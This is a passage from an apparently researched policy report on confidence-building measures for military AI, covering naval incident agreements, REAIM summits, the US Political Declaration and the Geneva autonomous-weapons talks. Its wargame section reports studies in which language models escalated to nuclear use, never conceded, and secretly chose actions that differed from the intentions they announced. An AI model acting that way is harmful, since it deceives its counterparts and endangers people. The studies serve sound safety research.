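The navies settle such disputes later, at a yearly meeting. An American crew that suspects a violation reports it promptly by message and sends a detailed written report within 15 working days. The head of the US Navy can use the first message to raise the matter with the Russian naval attaché without making a diplomatic protest. For the meeting, crews prepare a chronology of the signals exchanged, a reconstruction of both ships' tracks and, if possible, a video. The US Navy considers video by far the most convincing evidence and wants part of the filming ship in the foreground to give a sense of distance. American units must also write reports when the Russians accuse them of a violation.

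After the 1983 review, John Lehman, the US secretary of the navy, said that when the Americans complained about a pattern of Soviet harassment, "those practices stopped." The Soviets objected to how American aircraft closed in on their bombers, and the United States changed its procedures. Winkler (2022) recounts both examples in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*.

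Pedrozo reports that incidents fell from 100 to 40 a year within two years of the agreement. He also reports no serious incidents between the nearly 150 American and Soviet warships that supported opposing sides in the eastern Mediterranean during the 1973 Yom Kippur War. These figures are encouraging but do not prove that the agreement caused the improvement. Relations between the two governments were also getting better in 1972, and a count of incidents depends on what each navy chooses to report. The improvement was also incomplete, as Soviet warships deliberately bumped American ships again in the 1980s.

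### An agreement for autonomous systems

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an "international autonomous incidents agreement" in *AI and International Stability* (2021), a report for the Center for a New American Security. The agreement would set rules for how autonomous ships and aircraft behave near other countries' forces, especially in peacetime and early in a crisis. States would also share information about deployments in disputed areas and consult through military channels, possibly including a hotline. The agreement could be useful without being legally binding.

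Their main argument is that autonomy makes a state's behavior harder to interpret. If an uncrewed aircraft fires on a patrol, the other side cannot tell whether a political leader ordered the attack, a local commander exceeded orders or the software did something nobody wanted. The software may work as its engineers intended and still do the wrong thing. A human captain can understand an order such as "defend our claims, but don't start a war," while a program applies its rules even when they no longer fit the situation.

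The proposal is a more detailed version of the behavioral arms control that Giovannini recommended at Xiangshan. Horowitz and Scharre suggest that a state could begin on its own by declaring that its autonomous ships will fire only if fired upon. If its rivals declared the same, no autonomous ship would fire first as long as they all worked as intended.

Such rules can also collapse. Before the First World War, the laws of naval warfare required a warship to stop a merchant ship and provide for its crew's safety before sinking it. A submarine that surfaced to do this became an easy target, so the rule gave way to unrestricted submarine warfare. An autonomous weapon that must wait for the enemy to fire first is similarly vulnerable if the first shot can destroy it.

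The proposal remains little developed. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* describes a $100,000 grant to CNAS to study its feasibility, and an expert workshop on the subject. One participant believed that people had spent more hours thinking about such measures for uncrewed systems that day than in all the time before. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, still lists an incidents agreement on the 1972 model as an option.

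### Markings, notices, no-go areas and hotlines

States could also adopt individual measures without a full agreement. An autonomous boat could show a particular light or flag, or broadcast a radio signal, so that other crews know nobody is on board to answer them. Horowitz and Scharre doubt that a mark could reliably show how autonomous a craft is. Many systems switch between modes, and even their operators have sometimes misunderstood them. A state would also have an incentive to use false marks if they gave its boats an advantage.

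Under an advance-notice agreement, a navy would tell a rival, for example, that ten uncrewed boats will exercise in a certain area from Tuesday to Thursday. *Mitigating Miscalculation* (Alberque, Pomper and colleagues, 2026) finds that modest, clearly defined agreements between two countries to give notice of missile launches have been durable and successful. Small drones may be harder to cover, because a navy may want to operate them every day and keep some hidden.

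No-go areas would keep autonomous systems out of places where an accident would be especially dangerous, such as a demilitarized zone or an airline route. The 1989 US–Soviet agreement on dangerous military activities is a partial precedent, because it forbids each side to hamper the other's operations dangerously in a "Special Caution Area." But governments find it hardest to agree on no-go areas in the places where they are most needed. For example, if China kept its drones away from a disputed reef, it might seem to be giving up its claim.

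A government can also publish how it reviews and tests weapons. The United States already publishes some of this, despite the risk of helping a rival improve its own.

Thomas Shugart, a naval analyst at the same think tank, recommends in CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024) that rules cover things others can observe, such as a craft's position, speed, lights and broadcasts, and for some types whether it carries weapons. He advises against rules that depend on whether software or a remote pilot is in control, or on how a craft will respond to an attack, because outsiders cannot verify either. For example, a rival could not test a promise to fire only when fired upon without firing first.

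Shugart would start with an American declaration, joined by allies, and then extend existing US–China rules on encounters at sea and in the air to uncrewed craft. More ambitious steps would include common radio frequencies, a ban on blinding the sensors that drones use to avoid collisions, and a ban on putting nuclear weapons on uncrewed craft. Because either side could suspend any measure except the nuclear ban at any time, the deal would be easier both to sign and to abandon.

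### A collision at night

Suppose countries A and B both claim a stretch of sea. Three of A's uncrewed boats are patrolling there one night when one turns toward a B patrol ship with 40 people on board. The boat hits the ship at 25 knots and injures three sailors.

Without an agreement, B's captain does not know whether the boat was carrying explosives that failed to go off, or whether the other two are about to attack. A's government may have ordered the collision, a remote operator may have misjudged the distance, the navigation software may have failed, or a third party may have taken over the boat. The captain cannot tell which from the bridge. The captain has seconds to protect the crew and orders the gunners to destroy the other two boats.

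A's headquarters then loses contact with all three boats and learns from radar that B's ship has been firing. It may not know about the collision. Each navy first tells its government that the other side attacked. If A sends a warship and B sends aircraft, the next mistake could kill people.

Now suppose A and B have agreed to give notice of deployments, mark uncrewed boats and keep them at least 1,000 meters from each other's ships. Their boats must also show a signal when operators lose control of them, and the two navies have a hotline and hold annual reviews.

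| Time | Measure | What B learns | What B still does not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two days before | Notice of deployment | Three unarmed boats will patrol the area | Whether they really are unarmed |
| On first sight | Marking | Nobody is on board | Whether software or a remote operator is steering |
| About 78 seconds before impact | Minimum distance | The boat has broken a rule, so the ship should turn away and call A | Why it came closer |
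| Just before impact | Loss-of-control signal | A's operators may no longer be in command | Whether the signal is genuine |
| Minutes after | Hotline | A calls the collision an accident and promises to withdraw the other boats | Whether A is telling the truth about the first boat |
| Weeks after | Incident report and review | A's account of the fault, which B can compare with its own video and radar data | Whether A altered or withheld data |

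The minimum distance gives the captain a little over a minute if the boat heads straight for a stationary ship at 25 knots. This may be enough time to avoid the collision, but not to consult a government. The hotline matters most after the impact, because A can use it to promise to withdraw the other two boats as well as to deny responsibility. If the boats then turn around, B can see that A controls them and does not seem to want a fight.

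None of the measures proves what A intended. A could exploit the agreement by ramming the ship on purpose, switching on the loss-of-control signal and blaming the software. That excuse would become less credible with each use. At the annual review, B could present the tracks of several supposed accidents and demand that A keep that type of boat in port until engineers fix it. Hacking is harder to deal with because an intruder who takes over the boat could also switch off the signal and falsify its records.

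### Evidence from wargames

The scenario assumes that machines make crises more dangerous. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* discusses the extreme case, a "flash war" in which automated systems react to each other so fast that fighting spreads before people can intervene. No such war has happened, so researchers study the danger with wargames.

Early games used human players. In *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, a RAND study, Wong, Yurchak and colleagues (2020) had people play out a conflict in which both sides used AI and autonomous systems widely. The speed of these systems led to unintended escalation in the game. The researchers ran only one game and recommended more with other scenarios.

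Later studies gave the decisions to large language models. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared models with national-security experts in a simulated US–China crisis with two moves and 21 possible actions. The models and experts agreed on about half of the actions and differed systematically on the rest. How aggressive the models were depended on whether the researchers had them simulate a discussion among the players or simply list a team's decisions. Rivera et al. (2024) found that most models escalated in games among invented countries, often suddenly and unpredictably.

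Newer models have not behaved more cautiously in every test. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each turn, the two competing models announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. The available actions ranged from surrender to full nuclear war.

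At least one side made nuclear threats or preparations in every game. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. GPT-5.2 used them in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. No model used any of the eight options for making concessions or surrendering, even when it was losing.

Payne also built accidents into the game. The program occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one, and only that model was told it was an accident. Both times GPT-5.2 reached full nuclear war, it had chosen a less extreme action and an accident escalated it. Its opponent saw only the attack, much as B's captain saw only the boat. These cases support having a channel for explaining accidents, but Payne did not rerun the games with a hotline to test whether it would have helped.

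*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, August 2026) reports the largest test so far. Researchers at CSIS and the company Scale AI wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. They varied the country that the model advised and, in the escalation scenarios, the pressure it was under. They asked each of eight American and Chinese models every question five times and collected about 380,000 answers.

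In the escalation scenarios, the models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model. Nearly all of these answers recommended threats. Gemini recommended using nuclear weapons most often, in 1.9% of its answers, but was also the most likely to recommend no escalation. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. All five answers to the same escalation question agreed only 43% of the time.

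Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. Nine models played a game between two fictional countries, only one of which had nuclear weapons. The events leading up to the decisive round were identical, and only the language varied.

These experiments do not show how likely a real war is. Payne's tournament had no human players for comparison, and a chatbot that plays a president is very different from the software that steers a boat. A model may also treat a fictional crisis as a game to win. For confidence-building, the models' inconsistency matters more than their aggression. A government that gets different answers when it asks the same model the same question can hardly promise a rival how a system built on that model will behave. It could more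 reliably promise a fixed limit written in ordinary code, such as a minimum distance from foreign ships.

### Proposals from expert talks

The Chinese–European expert talks of 2024 and 2025 also covered confidence-building measures, and the participants recommended working in phases. According to Tsinghua University's CISS, the first phase would deal with technical problems such as bias and unreliable systems, and help each side understand the other's technical approach. States would also exchange more information so that they could respond to incidents in time.

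The experts wanted to slow down AI-assisted decisions at critical stages to leave room for human judgment. This would address speed more directly than a hotline. But a state that slows its own decisions has no way to confirm that its rival has done the same, and the experts did not suggest one. They also recommended regular meetings with defense and foreign-policy officials as observers, which would bring the talks closer to Track 1.5.

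The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) has worked on confidence-building measures for AI since at least 2023, when it published *AI and International Security* (Puscas, 2023), a study of the risks such measures would have to address. On July 1, 2026, UNIDIR's director, Robin Geiss, and other experts met Chinese scholars, some from the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences, at a Tsinghua seminar. One session covered the feasibility of confidence-building measures, and participants ended by discussing what governments could achieve within three years. The summary by CISS (2026) mentions "constructive recommendations" but does not list any.

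Zhou Bo, a retired PLA senior colonel, moderated the session on feasibility. In 2020, while still serving, he publicly called for US–China confidence-building measures, including on military AI, and cited the 1972 agreement as an example. This shows some interest in such measures within the Chinese military, although Zhou did not speak for the government.

### When nobody answers

Critics object that these measures fail when countries need them most. The United States and China signed agreements on military safety at sea and in the air in 1998 and 2014, but dangerous encounters continued. Shugart writes that Beijing tends to treat military contact as a reward for good American behavior, so it has often rejected American attempts to restore communication when relations were poor. India and China had several agreements on their disputed border but still fought deadly clashes in 2020. Rules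 also do little to restrain a state that intends to break them. In March 2023 a Russian military aircraft harassed an American drone over the Black Sea and collided with it, and Shugart doubts that any confidence-building measure would have prevented this.

A broken promise may make a crisis worse, because the other side can use the violation to justify retaliation. Shugart accepts that both sides might set aside his proposals in a serious US–China crisis. They might find attacking each other's drones a useful way to show resolve without killing anyone.

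Defenders reply that the measures are mainly meant to prevent crises, and that even partial compliance can save lives. In the 2020 clashes, Indian and Chinese soldiers mostly fought with fists and clubs instead of guns, in line with their earlier agreements. Shugart, Horowitz and Scharre all think this probably kept deaths down.

The best evidence for the defenders comes from 1980, a few months after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. That April, the United States accused Soviet ships and aircraft of repeatedly breaking the rules around the USS Harlan County, which was observing an exercise in the Barents Sea. American navy leaders considered postponing the annual review in Moscow. A legal adviser, M. J. Cifrino, argued that a delay might let the Soviets claim that the agreement no longer held, and that the review existed to deal with such complaints. The Americans went to Moscow two weeks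 later but declined the usual lavish entertainment outside the capital. Their hosts repeatedly pointed out that the Soviet navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

A similar agreement might not work between the United States and China. Pedrozo opposed a US–China version of the 1972 agreement, partly because the two countries interpret the law of the sea in incompatible ways, whereas the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted free access to the oceans. He added that most Chinese harassment between 2005 and 2009 came from civilian agencies, whose ships a navy-to-navy agreement would not cover. Uncrewed craft could widen that gap, because outsiders often cannot tell whether a boat belongs to a navy or a contractor. Pedrozo also argued that the Chinese navy was too weak to deserve equal treatment, but that argument is much less convincing now that it has more ships than the American navy.

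The 1980 case also suggests that a scheduled meeting may survive a crisis better than a hotline. Someone must decide to answer a call, and refusing is an easy way to show anger. The review already had a date, so the Americans needed Pentagon approval to postpone it and did not get it. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) discusses the incident line on AI risk that American officials announced before the September 2026 summit. The line would be more useful if the two sides also met regularly, because officers who already know each other could then test it and review how both sides had used it.

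## The US Political Declaration and the REAIM summits

On February 16, 2023, in The Hague, governments at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) agreed on a joint Call to Action, and the United States presented its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy. Both texts are voluntary and mainly set out how each state should manage its own forces, whereas most confidence-building measures apply to encounters between rival forces. In his *Speech by Minister Hoekstra at the REAIM summit closing event* (2023), Wopke Hoekstra, then the Dutch foreign minister, thanked the United States for responding to the Call to Action.

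### The ten measures of the Political Declaration

The final text of November 2023 contains ten measures that states should apply to their military AI:

- Make sure the armed forces adopt and implement the Declaration's principles.
- Take steps such as legal reviews to keep the use of AI lawful, and consider how AI could help protect civilians.
- Have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses, including weapons.
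- Take steps to minimize unintended bias.
- Ensure that relevant personnel take appropriate care in developing, deploying and using AI.
- Let the state's own defense personnel see and audit the methods, data sources, design procedures and documentation.
- Train the people who use AI, or approve its use, to understand its limits and guard against automation bias.
- Give each system explicit, well-defined uses.
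- Test safety, security and effectiveness throughout a system's life, and check that self-learning systems keep their critical safety features.
- Provide safeguards against failure, such as the ability to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways.

Endorsing states also promise to make their commitment public, release "appropriate information" about how they carry out the measures, and continue to discuss them with one another.

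Steene and Jenks (2023), in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, explain that the Declaration covers weapons, decision-support systems, and even software for payroll or promotions. Shawn Steene, a Pentagon official, helped develop the Declaration. The commentary also shows that the United States was already doing much of what the Declaration calls for. The measure on senior oversight matches the reviews that Directive 3000.09 requires for most autonomous weapons, and the measure on bias comes from a Pentagon ethical principle and closely resembles one of NATO's.

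Words such as "appropriate" and "relevant" let each state decide how much to do. Steene and Jenks defend this flexibility, arguing that testing should be stricter where a failure would do more damage. This is sensible, since a payroll program needs less testing than a weapon. But outsiders cannot check what level of testing a state has chosen. According to the commentary, the measure on audits does not give anyone outside a country's defense establishment a right to inspect its systems.

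The 2026 incident in which a chatbot misidentified a Chinese ship's cargo is a useful test of the measures because it happened in the armed forces of the country that wrote them. A general-purpose chatbot is hard to reconcile with "explicit, well-defined uses," since people value it for doing almost anything. The analyst who relied on it twice might also have needed better training. The public accounts do not establish that the United States broke its pledge, but they show that endorsing the measures did not prevent the kind of error they describe.

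### The working groups and Washington's retreat

The Declaration gained supporters quickly. The United States announced 32 endorsing states on November 1, 2023. Later that month Vergun (2023), in *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries*, reported 47, and by March 2024 there were 54. They included Britain, Japan, Australia and Singapore, as well as Libya and the Dominican Republic, according to CNAS's *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024). States did not have to show that they could carry out the measures before endorsing them, so Libya could endorse them despite having rival governments at the time.

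The State Department hosted the first plenary meeting on March 19–20, 2024, for 161 participants from 60 countries. Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024) reports that endorsing states used the meeting to plan three working groups. The United States and Canada would share the job of chairing them with Portugal, Austria and Bahrain. The United States wanted to hold a plenary every year, each in a different endorsing country. A State Department official told Breaking Defense that smaller groups would hold workshops, exchanges and wargames between plenaries and report back.

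The groups have left little public record of results. UN Web TV's description of the UN side event *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* mentions expert exchanges, shared practices and help for states with less experience, but names no policy that changed as a result.

By 2026 the United States had largely stopped leading the effort. *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* (Horowitz and Kahn, February 2026) refers to the Declaration's capacity-building as work "previously done" and suggests that REAIM take over some of it. Horowitz, a former Biden official, knows the effort well but also has an interest in seeing it continue. The Trump administration does not appear to have formally withdrawn from the Declaration. In June 2026 it issued two directives that *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) contrasts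 with the free hand it earlier gave technology firms. The administration has thus become somewhat more cautious about AI at home, but that does not necessarily mean it will ask other countries to do the same.

### Three summits and three texts

The REAIM summits grew out of a 2021 motion in which the Dutch parliament called on its government to work on a treaty regulating autonomous weapons, according to DutchNews' *Dutch, US sign call to action over responsible use of AI* (2023). The result was much less binding than a treaty, but it covered all military uses of AI. The summits also included companies and researchers. The Government of the Netherlands' *REAIM 2023* (2023) reports that 2,000 people from 100 countries attended the summit in The Hague, including 80 government representatives.

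| | The Hague, February 2023 | Seoul, September 2024 | A Coruña, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Call to Action, 25 points | Blueprint for Action, 20 points | Pathways to Action, 28 paragraphs |
| States attending | About 80 | More than 90 | 85 |
| States endorsing at the close | 57 to 60, depending on the source | 61 | 35 |
| Later count | 58 | 63 | 45 |
| United States | Endorsed | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
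| China | Endorsed | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

The Call to Action asked states to ensure that humans remain responsible and accountable for decisions in military uses of AI. It also called for appropriate safeguards, human oversight and exchanges of good practice. RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, described it as very broad and meant mainly to encourage further dialogue. Human rights experts and academics complained that it was not legally binding and did not address concerns such as AI-guided drones, according to Reuters' *US, China, other nations urge 'responsible' use of military artificial intelligence*.

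Courthouse News reported that about 20 of the governments at The Hague had not signed by the end of the summit. It put the number of supporters at 60, while Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* counted 57. The figure of 58 comes from *Responsible by Design* (2025), a later report by the summits' expert commission, GC REAIM.

The Seoul text, which appears in full in REAIM's *Responsible AI in the Military Domain* (2024), is more specific about the dangers, singling out AI-enabled weapons, decision-support systems for combat, and AI in cyber, electronic and information warfare. It also calls for appropriate human involvement, including measures on "human judgement and control over the use of force." But endorsing states commit only to further discussion of testing, national oversight and training. The text also stresses that responsible AI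 should not hamper research and innovation.

The South Korean Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024) records 61 supporters at the close of the summit. According to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit on Use of AI* (2024), India and Israel attended but did not sign, and the organizers excluded Russia over its invasion of Ukraine.

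At A Coruña the drafters turned from principles to administration. In Pathways to Action, REAIM (2026) invited states to:

- appoint a national official for responsible military AI
- write testing requirements into doctrine and procurement
- link each system to the uses for which engineers have tested it
- keep audit trails and a way to report incidents

It suggested that countries exchange legal-review methods, hold joint exercises, arrange visits to facilities and set up crisis-communication arrangements. It also mentioned the possibility that artificial general intelligence or superintelligence could advance faster than methods for checking it.

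These recommendations overlap with several parts of the joint safety standard described earlier, but they contain no thresholds, test procedures or deadlines. The text is also weaker than the Seoul one in some ways. It does not contain the phrase "human control" or the Seoul clause on nuclear weapons. It says that decision-support systems should support human judgment and not replace it, but that the degree of human involvement depends on the circumstances. Several of the new measures are for states to "consider" or "encourage," and states would share information only "where consistent with national security."

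### Why the United States and China stayed out

China endorsed the Call to Action in 2023 while recommending that states work through the United Nations. Lee's *Sixty countries endorse 'blueprint' for AI use in military; China opts out* reported that China was among roughly 30 countries that sent a representative to Seoul but did not support the blueprint. GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* (2024) linked the refusal to a clause calling for human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on the use of nuclear weapons.

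The word "informing" could make the clause very broad, because it might cover software that warns leaders of incoming missiles. Two months later, Xi agreed with President Biden that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, a narrower commitment. China may therefore have objected to the breadth of the Seoul clause more than to its principle. The text's call for controls to keep harmful military AI away from "irresponsible actors" may also have bothered Beijing, which has long opposed American export controls, though neither explanation is official.

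The hosts postponed the third summit from September 2025 to February 2026. By then the United States had also changed its position, and both it and China opted out of the declaration. Waldersee (2026), in *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, reported that around a third of the 85 countries attending had endorsed the text. The 35 that endorsed it were 41% of those attending, still far below the roughly two-thirds in Seoul. By July the number had risen to 45, according to the *A Coruña Declaration* page of Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026), including three states with nuclear weapons, Britain, France and Pakistan.

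Neither Washington nor Beijing gave a clear public reason for its refusal at A Coruña. Waldersee quotes no American official on the decision, and the Chinese foreign ministry's summary of its delegate's remarks sets out principles without mentioning the declaration. According to Geopolitechs, Jin Liang, the Beijing Daily journalist who also analyzed China's refusal, attributed the American one to a desire to protect the country's technological lead, avoid writing rules with countries such as China, and keep its options open on autonomous weapons.

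Those motives may be real, but they do not explain the timing, because the United States had the same lead when it endorsed the texts of 2023 and 2024, the first of them alongside China. The change of administration is a better explanation. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) lists that change among the likely reasons the United States began voting against UN resolutions on autonomous weapons in 2025. The United States also opposed that year's resolution on military AI, which the Netherlands and South Korea sponsored. Horowitz and Kahn noted that the American and Chinese delegations were both much smaller at A Coruña than in Seoul.

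American policy may also have influenced other governments. Several delegates told Waldersee that tension between the United States and its European allies had made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, which all border Russia and rely heavily on American protection, are not on Spain's list. Yet all four had co-sponsored the Dutch and South Korean resolution two months earlier, despite American opposition. If they stayed away from the A Coruña text to avoid annoying Washington, their thinking must have changed over the winter. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) points to fears in those weeks that the United States might annex Greenland.

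The text also played a part. Yasmin Afina, a UNIDIR researcher who advised on the process, told Waldersee that some states were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies, even non-binding ones. Her colleague Giacomo Persi Paoli had warned in Seoul that many countries might not want to engage if the process went "too fast, too soon." But the Blueprint was more concrete than the Call to Action and still gained a few endorsements overall, despite losing China's, so the fall at A Coruña was probably due more to politics than to the wording.

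### The Global Commission's report

The Dutch government set up the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain at the first summit. It had 18 members (Edinburgh Law School, 2025), and Yun Byung-se, a former South Korean foreign minister, chaired it. Its members included Horowitz, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and Kenneth Payne, who ran the nuclear wargames with language models. The commission published its report on September 24, 2025.

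The central idea of the GC REAIM report is "responsibility by design": engineers and armed forces address law and ethics from the first plans for a system until they retire it. Such a system might show a targeting officer the age of the intelligence behind each recommendation. This approach is a useful correction to policies that rely on the final operator. GC REAIM warns that operators may become "rubber stampers" and may have little ability to correct flaws that developers left in the software.

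The report is based on three principles: military AI must comply with international law, people must remain responsible for critical decisions through structured design and testing, and institutions must give those people the training and support to make informed judgments. It then makes five core recommendations, only two of which RSIS found in the A Coruña text.

| Core recommendation | In the A Coruña text? |
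|---|---|
| Base military AI on international law and ethical principles | Yes |
| Agree, at a legally binding level, that humans will control decisions to authorize nuclear use | No |
| Adopt national policies that guarantee human responsibility, with training and rigorous testing | Yes |
| Establish a permanent dialogue among states, industry and civil society | No |
| Create a central network of experts to spread knowledge | No, apart from a mention of knowledge-sharing hubs |

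The heading of the nuclear recommendation calls for a legally binding agreement, but the text below it also allows "national policy declarations," which a government can usually change on its own. RSIS attributes the recommendation's omission at A Coruña to the reluctance of nuclear-armed states to accept conditions on their arsenals. That is plausible for a binding agreement, but the United States had accepted a non-binding nuclear clause in Seoul.

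In UNODA's *Remarks at Global Commission of REAIM* (2025), Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's top disarmament official, welcomed the call for a binding nuclear instrument and praised the report's red lines, including one against using AI to select and engage targets autonomously. That red line would rule out autonomous weapons as most states describe them, but it is not among the five core recommendations.

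Further down, the commission calls on states to negotiate a legally binding agreement to prevent military AI incidents, with some transparency in peacetime. Horowitz and Scharre had proposed a similar agreement in 2021 but thought it could work without legal force. The commission also proposes a shared record of incidents and a system in which armed forces assess themselves and review one another. The A Coruña text kept only weaker versions, such as national incident reporting and "considering" crisis communication.

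The commission was also more skeptical than the summits about the benefits of AI. The Seoul and A Coruña texts both say that AI can help protect civilians. GC REAIM found little empirical evidence that using AI to identify targets reduces civilian harm, in line with what Airwars found in Somalia. But the commission saw promise in using AI for humanitarian tasks such as locating civilians and finding safe corridors.

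### Have voluntary commitments changed anything?

Supporters of voluntary texts have a good argument that states can agree on them quickly. The Political Declaration gathered 54 endorsements in 13 months, while the Geneva expert group had been meeting since 2017 without agreeing on a new instrument. Horowitz and Kahn add that armed forces already adopting AI want to know how to use it safely and effectively. Diplomats who discuss only prohibitions may have little to offer them, whereas REAIM includes officers and engineers in its discussions.

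But endorsements are a poor measure of practice. There is no clear public example of a state that changed a doctrine, weapons policy or purchase because of the Declaration or a REAIM text. The United States had most of the Declaration's measures in place before issuing it. Britain issued a directive on dependable AI in defense in 2024, after endorsing both 2023 texts, but it had published its own principles in 2022. Some changes may be secret, and a small country could have copied a training rule without announcing it. Still, endorsing states promised to release information about implementation, so the lack of examples counts against the claim that good practice is spreading quickly.

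The claim that voluntary texts prepare the way for binding law has slightly more support. The Netherlands and South Korea took the subject from REAIM to the UN General Assembly, whose 2025 resolution led to the talks on military AI in Geneva in June 2026. This is procedural progress, because states now discuss the subject in a body open to all of them. The summits themselves have not moved closer to law. All three texts they produced in three years were non-binding, and the Commission's two proposals for legally binding agreements were dropped during the drafting at A Coruña.

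Critics also worry that separate initiatives compete with the United Nations. Bruun and colleagues note that the UN secretary-general's 2025 report on military AI records the view that such efforts could cause fragmentation and undermine more inclusive ones. RSIS disagrees in the case of REAIM, because the governments behind it also sponsored the UN resolutions. The criticism applies better to the Political Declaration, which Washington developed before inviting other states to endorse it.

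The American reversal is the critics' strongest evidence. The United States promoted voluntary rules under one president and stepped back under the next, without giving notice or breaking a treaty. A binding agreement would not have prevented this, since the United States withdrew from its missile treaty with Russia in 2019, but treaty withdrawal is at least public, and other parties can see it coming and respond. The Dutch defense minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments face a "prisoner's dilemma," in which they want responsible limits but fear restricting themselves more than their adversaries do. Voluntary pledges do little to remove that fear because nobody can check them.

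Horowitz and Kahn want middle powers to continue without worrying too much about how far Washington and Beijing take part. This could work for domestic safety. Spain's list includes Ukraine and Türkiye, both major drone makers, and large arms buyers such as Germany and Japan. If those buyers wrote the A Coruña provisions on testing and audit trails into their contracts, American suppliers would have to meet them whatever Washington had endorsed. Continuing without the two powers would help much less with a collision between American and Chinese drones. The summit in Spain ended without naming a host for a fourth.

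## The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

The Geneva talks cover only autonomous weapons, so they are narrower than the REAIM summits, but they could lead to a binding treaty. The CCW is a short framework convention to which states attach protocols on particular types of weapon. Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons under it since 2014. In November 2026 they agreed to spend two years writing an "instrument" on the subject, without deciding whether it will be legally binding.

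### The first meetings and the guiding principles of 2019

In 2013 the parties to the CCW called for an informal meeting of experts on lethal autonomous weapons. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* lists three such meetings, in 2014, 2015 and 2016. The parties set the convention's direction at review conferences about every five years, and at the fifth, in December 2016, they created the Group of Governmental Experts. Despite its name, the group consists mostly of diplomats, advised by lawyers, officers and engineers.

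The group settled on 11 guiding principles in 2019, and the parties endorsed them that November. The main ones are:

- International humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons.
- Humans remain responsible for decisions to use these weapons, because accountability cannot pass to a machine.
- Interaction between humans and machines, which may take various forms, should ensure that any use of the weapons is lawful.
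- States must determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon.
- Developers should assess and reduce risks, and states should consider safeguards against hacking, theft and acquisition by terrorists.

The 11 principles mostly repeated existing law or good engineering practice. Their vague phrase about human-machine interaction let the group avoid choosing between "human control," which many states wanted, and "human judgment," the term in American policy. The principles gave diplomats a common starting point, but an armed force could accept all of them without changing any of its weapons.

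### Banning some weapons and restricting the rest

The Sixth Review Conference ended in December 2021 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty, after Russia, India, the United States and others resisted one. In 2022, Finland, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden proposed a two-tier approach. States would ban autonomous weapons that cannot be used in line with humanitarian law and regulate the rest, for example by limiting their targets, flight time and area of operation.

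Many governments now accept this structure but disagree about what belongs in the first tier. A cautious version of that tier covers only weapons that are already unlawful, such as those whose effects no commander can limit. Supporters say it would give military lawyers clearer criteria, while critics object that it would ban nothing new.

The ICRC (2026) wants to go further. Its working paper for the expert group's last session repeated its call for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and proposed restricting the rest to "military objectives by nature." A tank qualifies because it is always military equipment. A farmhouse is a lawful target only while fighters are using it, which is much harder for software to recognize.

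The hypothetical drone that spends two hours searching for armored vehicles could be lawful under both versions, subject to limits in the second tier. If engineers retrained it to attack people on foot, the ICRC's version would ban it. The cautious version would allow it unless it was impossible to use lawfully, and states would probably disagree about how to prove that.

### Three years of drafting

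In 2023 the parties asked the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). The elements could be used in either a treaty or a non-binding text, so states that opposed a treaty could help write them without conceding anything. This was the group's first three-year mandate, and the parties hoped the group would finish before the end of 2025 (Government of the Netherlands, *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*).

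The chair, the Dutch disarmament ambassador Robert in den Bosch, worked from a "rolling text" that he revised as delegations proposed changes. The group met formally for 30 days over the three years, in addition to informal consultations. By December 2025 it had provisional consensus on several formulations. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) states the condition that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus." States can therefore trade concessions across the whole document, but any of them can also reopen a paragraph on the last day.

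The parties' annual meeting in 2025 lasted only 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that monitors the talks. Delegations skipped the general debate and adopted a report that set the dates for 2026. In den Bosch told Reuters in March 2026 that progress was urgently needed (Le Poidevin, 2026). The group adopted its final report by consensus on September 4, the last day of its last session.

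### The elements of September 2026

In den Bosch described the report at a preparatory meeting the following week. The machine-generated transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention* also records delegations' views on what had been added to the text and removed from it.

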